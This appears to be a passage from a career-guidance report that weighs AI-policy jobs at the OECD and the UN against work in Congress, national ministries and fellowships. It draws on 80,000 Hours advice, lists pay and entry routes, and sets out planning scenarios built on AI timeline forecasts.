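Countries other than the United States and China also need somewhere to coordinate. According to Mills, a UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, took no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. GPAI's membership has roughly tripled since 2020, which suggests that governments see some value in belonging. Coordination could also give governments some power over developers if several large markets adopted similar requirements, since companies want to sell in all of them.

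The November vote shows how hard this would be. The EU, Japan and Canada voted against the draft and Mexico voted for it, although all of them take part in GPAI. Zambia abstained over money, and a Zambian official might reasonably care more about the cost of sending people to New York than about a resolution's exact wording. The countries outside the two AI powers agree that they want more say, but on little else. So far, the evidence that these bodies let such countries meet is stronger than the evidence that the meetings have changed what a frontier developer does.

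Scientific assessment faces the fewest political obstacles because it doesn't require agreement on rules. The UN Panel completed its first report in three months and presented it at the July Dialogue, whereas the OECD's paper on AI incidents took sixteen months. The comparison isn't quite fair, since governments had to approve the OECD's definition and would then be expected to use it, but it shows how much time a group can save when it doesn't need every government's consent.

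We can't judge from the report's speed whether it will change policy. Its most likely users are governments with few AI experts of their own. Wang and Chen report that Song Haitao, a member of the Panel, told the Dialogue that countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity to assess AI systems, audit their safety and set standards. A good report could help those governments decide what to buy and what to ask of suppliers. It would probably matter less to the United States, which is home to the developers and many of the leading researchers.

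## What does such a job do for a career, and when is it the better choice?

A job at the OECD or the UN can be a good choice for people who can't work for the US government, and for officials with a ministry to return to. For an American who could work on AI in Congress, that is usually the better choice. Much of the benefit of an international job comes years later, in the jobs that follow it.

### What the career guides say

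The nonprofit 80,000 Hours gives some of the most detailed advice on AI policy careers. In a 2023 review of AI governance work, it rated jobs in international organisations and non-US governments below US government jobs in expected impact, mainly because the leading AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain are subject to US law. It saw the other jobs as complementary to US government work, and as options for the many people who can't or don't want to work on US policy. It also described the OECD as the most prominent international actor on AI policy up to then.

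That judgement predates the AI Act, GPAI's merger with the OECD and the UN's new Panel and Dialogue, and 80,000 Hours seems to have added little to it since. Its *AI policy in the US government*, from 2026, makes much the same case for Washington, and adds that putting a policy into practice is often a bigger bottleneck than thinking of one. Its *AI policy and strategy research* recommends think tanks, US agencies and AI companies, among other employers, but no intergovernmental body. A page on its job board still names the OECD's AI observatory as a key international player, but doesn't assess the jobs there. As of early 2026, 80,000 Hours had last updated its general review of AI governance careers in August 2024, according to its *Topic archive*.

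80,000 Hours' silence on these jobs is only weak evidence against them, since it deliberately concentrates on the United States. People who favour international work argue that countries often base their strategies and laws on international frameworks. The AI Act's definition of AI partly supports this claim. But these people also tell applicants to be patient, and how long applicants can wait depends on how fast AI develops.

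### Ways in

The OECD advertised for junior analysts in its AI division in the summer of 2025. According to the OECD's *Junior Policy Analysts*, applicants needed an advanced degree in a subject such as law, economics or computer science, and at least two years' experience in policy analysis. They also needed fluent English or French and a commitment to learn the other. Pay started at EUR 5,902 a month, free of French income tax, plus allowances for those eligible. The OECD planned to fill several posts and hadn't decided what type of contract to offer.

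Only nationals of OECD or GPAI countries could apply for the post, which excluded citizens of China, Nigeria and most other countries. Despite its title, the post is more of a second job than a first one. Students can try an internship instead, which 80,000 Hours recommends as a low-commitment way to find out whether policy work suits them.

The UN's main entry route for graduates is its Young Professionals Programme, an annual exam for people aged 32 or under. Candidates need a university degree and the nationality of a participating country, according to the UN. The list of countries changes every year because only countries with few or no nationals in the UN Secretariat can take part (UN, 2024). Candidates don't need work experience.

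Passing the exam doesn't guarantee a job. According to the UN's *YPP Exam* notice, successful candidates go on a roster for three years, and those the UN picks start on a two-year contract. The exam covers only subjects in which the UN wants staff. In 2025 the only subject was global communications, which is little help to someone who wants to work on AI governance.

The UN is a difficult place to find work in any case:

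- **January 2026:** The UN abolished some 2,900 posts, according to Navarro (2026), in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*.
- **July:** The UN planned no further layoffs for the time being but didn't rule them out, according to Swissinfo's *Pressure eased on UN layoffs, official says in Geneva* (2026). That month the UN's controller warned that cash for the regular budget would run out by the end of August unless members paid more, as Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reported.
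- **September:** A US official said that Washington wanted to cut the budget by over $1 billion and that 4,000 posts could go, according to IANS's *US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts* (2026).
- **October:** Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a 2027 budget 1.2% below the 2026 one, with more posts to abolish or downgrade, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

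The proposed cut for 2027 is small, but newcomers may have to compete with experienced staff who have lost their posts. Some governments pay for their young citizens to work at the UN for a few years as Junior Professional Officers. For people from those countries, this is probably a better route than the exam, because the post doesn't depend on the UN's regular budget.

The official's ministry and the organisation agree the terms of a secondment, including its length and who pays the salary.

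### What the job gives and what it costs

80,000 Hours divides career capital into skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and runway (enough savings to take risks). An OECD job offers a good deal of the first three. The OECD wanted junior analysts to compare national policies, draft reports, prepare meetings of delegates and keep in touch with officials in national capitals. After two years, an analyst might know the people responsible for AI in a dozen ministries and roughly what wording each would accept.

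Few other junior jobs teach this. It is most useful to employers that deal with several governments at once, such as a foreign ministry, a regulator or the policy team of an AI company. A congressional office would probably prefer someone who had spent the two years in Washington.

The main drawback is that a junior analyst has little authority and may wait a long time for more. 80,000 Hours generally advises against low-level jobs in the US civil service as a first step into AI policy, because reaching a senior post usually takes so long. The same objection applies to the OECD. It matters less for people who plan to leave after two or three years and use what they learned elsewhere.

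International civil servants also usually need permission to publish or speak about their organisation's work, and they can't easily criticise a member government. This makes it harder to build a public reputation, although OECD working papers name their authors. These limits are a bigger drawback than usual for people who want to work in Washington, since 80,000 Hours advises them to become known by writing online about AI policy.

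An OECD analyst also works at a distance from frontier developers and mostly sees what they choose to tell governments. Someone who tests models for a living learns more about what they can do. The distance is a serious drawback for a person with technical training, because knowledge of AI systems goes out of date quickly.

People do move between national and international posts, as the current head of the OECD's AI division has. But the success stories that 80,000 Hours tells are about people who built their careers elsewhere. According to 80,000 Hours, the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, later advised the US president on technology and national security. In an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in May 2026, co-founder Benjamin Todd described how Jess Whittlestone went from studying philosophy at Oxford to the UK's Behavioural Insights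 Team. She later became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

Career guides feature such people because they did well, so their stories reveal little about anyone else's chances. A count of where OECD analysts work ten years after leaving would be much better evidence, but none seems to exist.

### An American with an offer from Congress

Suppose an American citizen has job offers from a senator who is active on AI and from the OECD's AI division. The Senate job offers more influence now. Congress can pass laws that bind the frontier developers, and members rely on their staff for subjects they have no time to learn. Aides in a senator's own office cover many subjects, while committee staff do more of the bill writing. Moving from a senator's office to a committee is common, according to 80,000 Hours.

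Congress may pass nothing important on AI, especially under a president who opposes robust regulation. But that president's officials can also block a strong text at the OECD, so taking a job there doesn't avoid the problem. A Senate aide can at least work on changing the American position.

The aide's influence also depends on who would otherwise get the job. Many people apply for jobs in Washington, and the next applicant might be just as good. Still, the OECD can recruit from 46 countries, whereas most federal jobs are open only to US citizens. An American who goes to Paris gives up an opportunity that most people interested in AI policy don't have.

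The Senate job has drawbacks too. The hours are long, job security is low, and working for one party closes off many posts with the other. A bad law is also harder to undo than a bad OECD paper, and 80,000 Hours thinks that US government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other governance careers.

Even so, the Senate job is the better choice for most people in this position. Two years of policy work in Congress would also help meet the OECD's experience requirement, so they could still apply there later. The OECD would be the better choice if the senator's office did little work on AI, or if the person wanted a career in diplomacy and couldn't stand party politics.

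### A ministry official offered a secondment

Suppose a European ministry offers one of its officials two years at the OECD. Whether she should go depends mostly on her current job.

She should probably stay if she is one of two people in a small ministry who understand AI, and the one who writes the delegate's instructions for GPAI and helps to apply the AI Act. If she leaves, somebody who knows much less may decide her country's position. She would give up a say over her government's vote for a drafting job without a vote. Applying the Act is also the kind of work that 80,000 Hours considers a bottleneck in Washington, and there is no obvious reason why it should be easier in Europe.

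Or she may be one of twenty officials in a large ministry, where four managers rewrite everything she drafts. Her absence would make little difference there, and governments often leave alone what an analyst in Paris writes. In that case the secondment gives her more influence straight away.

It also gives her better career capital than most people get from the OECD, because she has a job to return to where she can use it. She would come back with contacts in other ministries and know how the secretariat works, and she could become the delegate herself. But her ministry might send her back to an unrelated subject. Before accepting, she should find out which post she would return to and what she would work on in Paris. Two years on the questions in the HAIP form would probably be more useful than two years on general country reviews.

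Her next best option may instead be a transfer to an institute that tests frontier models, if her country has one, as the United Kingdom does. The move would bring her closer to the developers and keep her inside government.

### A machine learning graduate without US citizenship

A new graduate with a master's degree in machine learning has the right kind of degree for the OECD but lacks the two years of policy experience. So at this point they are mainly choosing how to get that experience.

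Most US federal jobs require citizenship. Some congressional jobs are open to green card holders, and many think tanks hire foreigners, according to 80,000 Hours. Fellowships are another option. The 80,000 Hours job board lists summer 2027 places in Washington and the United Kingdom with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* lists a research fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The Horizon Fellowship places people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Wildeford's *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy* gives the Horizon Fellowship's terms for the 2026 group.

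| Route | Pay | Main obstacle or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| OECD junior analyst | From EUR 5,902 a month | Two years' policy experience; nationality of an OECD or GPAI country |
| UN young professional | UN salary at grade P-2 | Nationality; exam subject; no guaranteed job |
| GovAI, Washington | About $25,000 | Lasts one summer |
| GovAI, United Kingdom | £14,000 | Lasts one summer |
| IAPS | $18,000 | Latest deadline was in September 2026 |
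| Horizon | $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows | Applicants must already have the right to work in the US |

The choice can depend heavily on the graduate's nationality. An Indian could do a fellowship, work for two years at a think tank and then apply to the OECD, but a Chinese graduate can't work there. China took part in the UN's 2025 exam, according to the Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *UN Young Professionals Programme 2025-26* (2025), but the only subject was communications.

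A job in the government at home is also worth considering for a graduate from a smaller country. A ministry in Malta or Serbia, both GPAI members, may have nobody who has trained a model. A technically trained recruit there could be writing the instructions for the country's delegate within a few years, and would have more leverage than one analyst among many in Paris. The work would also count as policy experience if the graduate later applied to the OECD. This advantage mostly disappears in a large ministry with plenty of technical staff, so a fellowship is probably the better start in that case.

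### If AI takes over AI research in 2027, or a decade later

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The group counts AI as able to do this roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. It also put the chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

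If they are right, most junior international jobs come too late. Even if the graduate started at the OECD in March 2027, a paper they drafted there would come out in July 2028 if it took as long to approve as the one on AI incidents. The UN exam would be slower still, because the graduate could spend up to three years on the roster after getting the result. The graduate would do better to look for work that could matter within months, such as testing models or advising a government that already wants help.

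The official with real influence at home would have even more reason to stay there. The American should still choose Congress, because an aide could be drafting a bill within weeks if legislators suddenly wanted to act on AI.

But an early arrival could make international work more valuable in one way. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown in frontier AI development, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Governments negotiating such an agreement would need people who understand AI and can draft a text that other countries will accept. The United States and China would probably leave the main terms to officials they already trusted. An experienced delegate or former secondee might advise them, but someone who joined the OECD in 2027 almost certainly would not.

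If this kind of AI arrives a decade later, around 2037, career capital matters much more. The graduate would have time for a fellowship, three years in Paris and a senior post at home. The ministry official could go on secondment and return well before the most important decisions. Even the American would have time for a few years at the OECD, though Congress would still be the more direct way to influence the developers.

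Nobody knows which of these futures to plan for. Less than three months before the AI Futures Project's November update, even its most aggressive model implied a chance of under 4% for the speed-up in AI progress that the group now thinks has happened. Its forecast has moved far in one direction and could also move back.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd guessed that someone with ten years in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. At the lower figure, his reasoning favours building up a career first if the chance of being in time is above 10%, since a one-in-ten chance of doing ten times as much good breaks even. If each person's work now is worth three times as much because so few people are doing it, the chance has to be above 30%.

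The calculation is very different for a senior official. If a secondment would make her only 20% more effective afterwards, and she could do little of use while away, the chance would have to be above 83%. These figures are illustrative, and people do some useful work while they build a career. But they show why Todd advised younger people to plan for somewhat later dates and established people to focus on the near future.

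AI will also change which parts of an international job are worth learning. AI can increasingly compare forty national strategies and draft a summary. According to Qureshi, who interviewed him, Todd expects social skills and messy judgements to hold their value for longer. Governments will probably still want a person they trust to speak for them for some time. An analyst who takes a job in Paris should therefore spend as much time as possible with the delegates, even if somebody else, or an AI, writes more of the reports.
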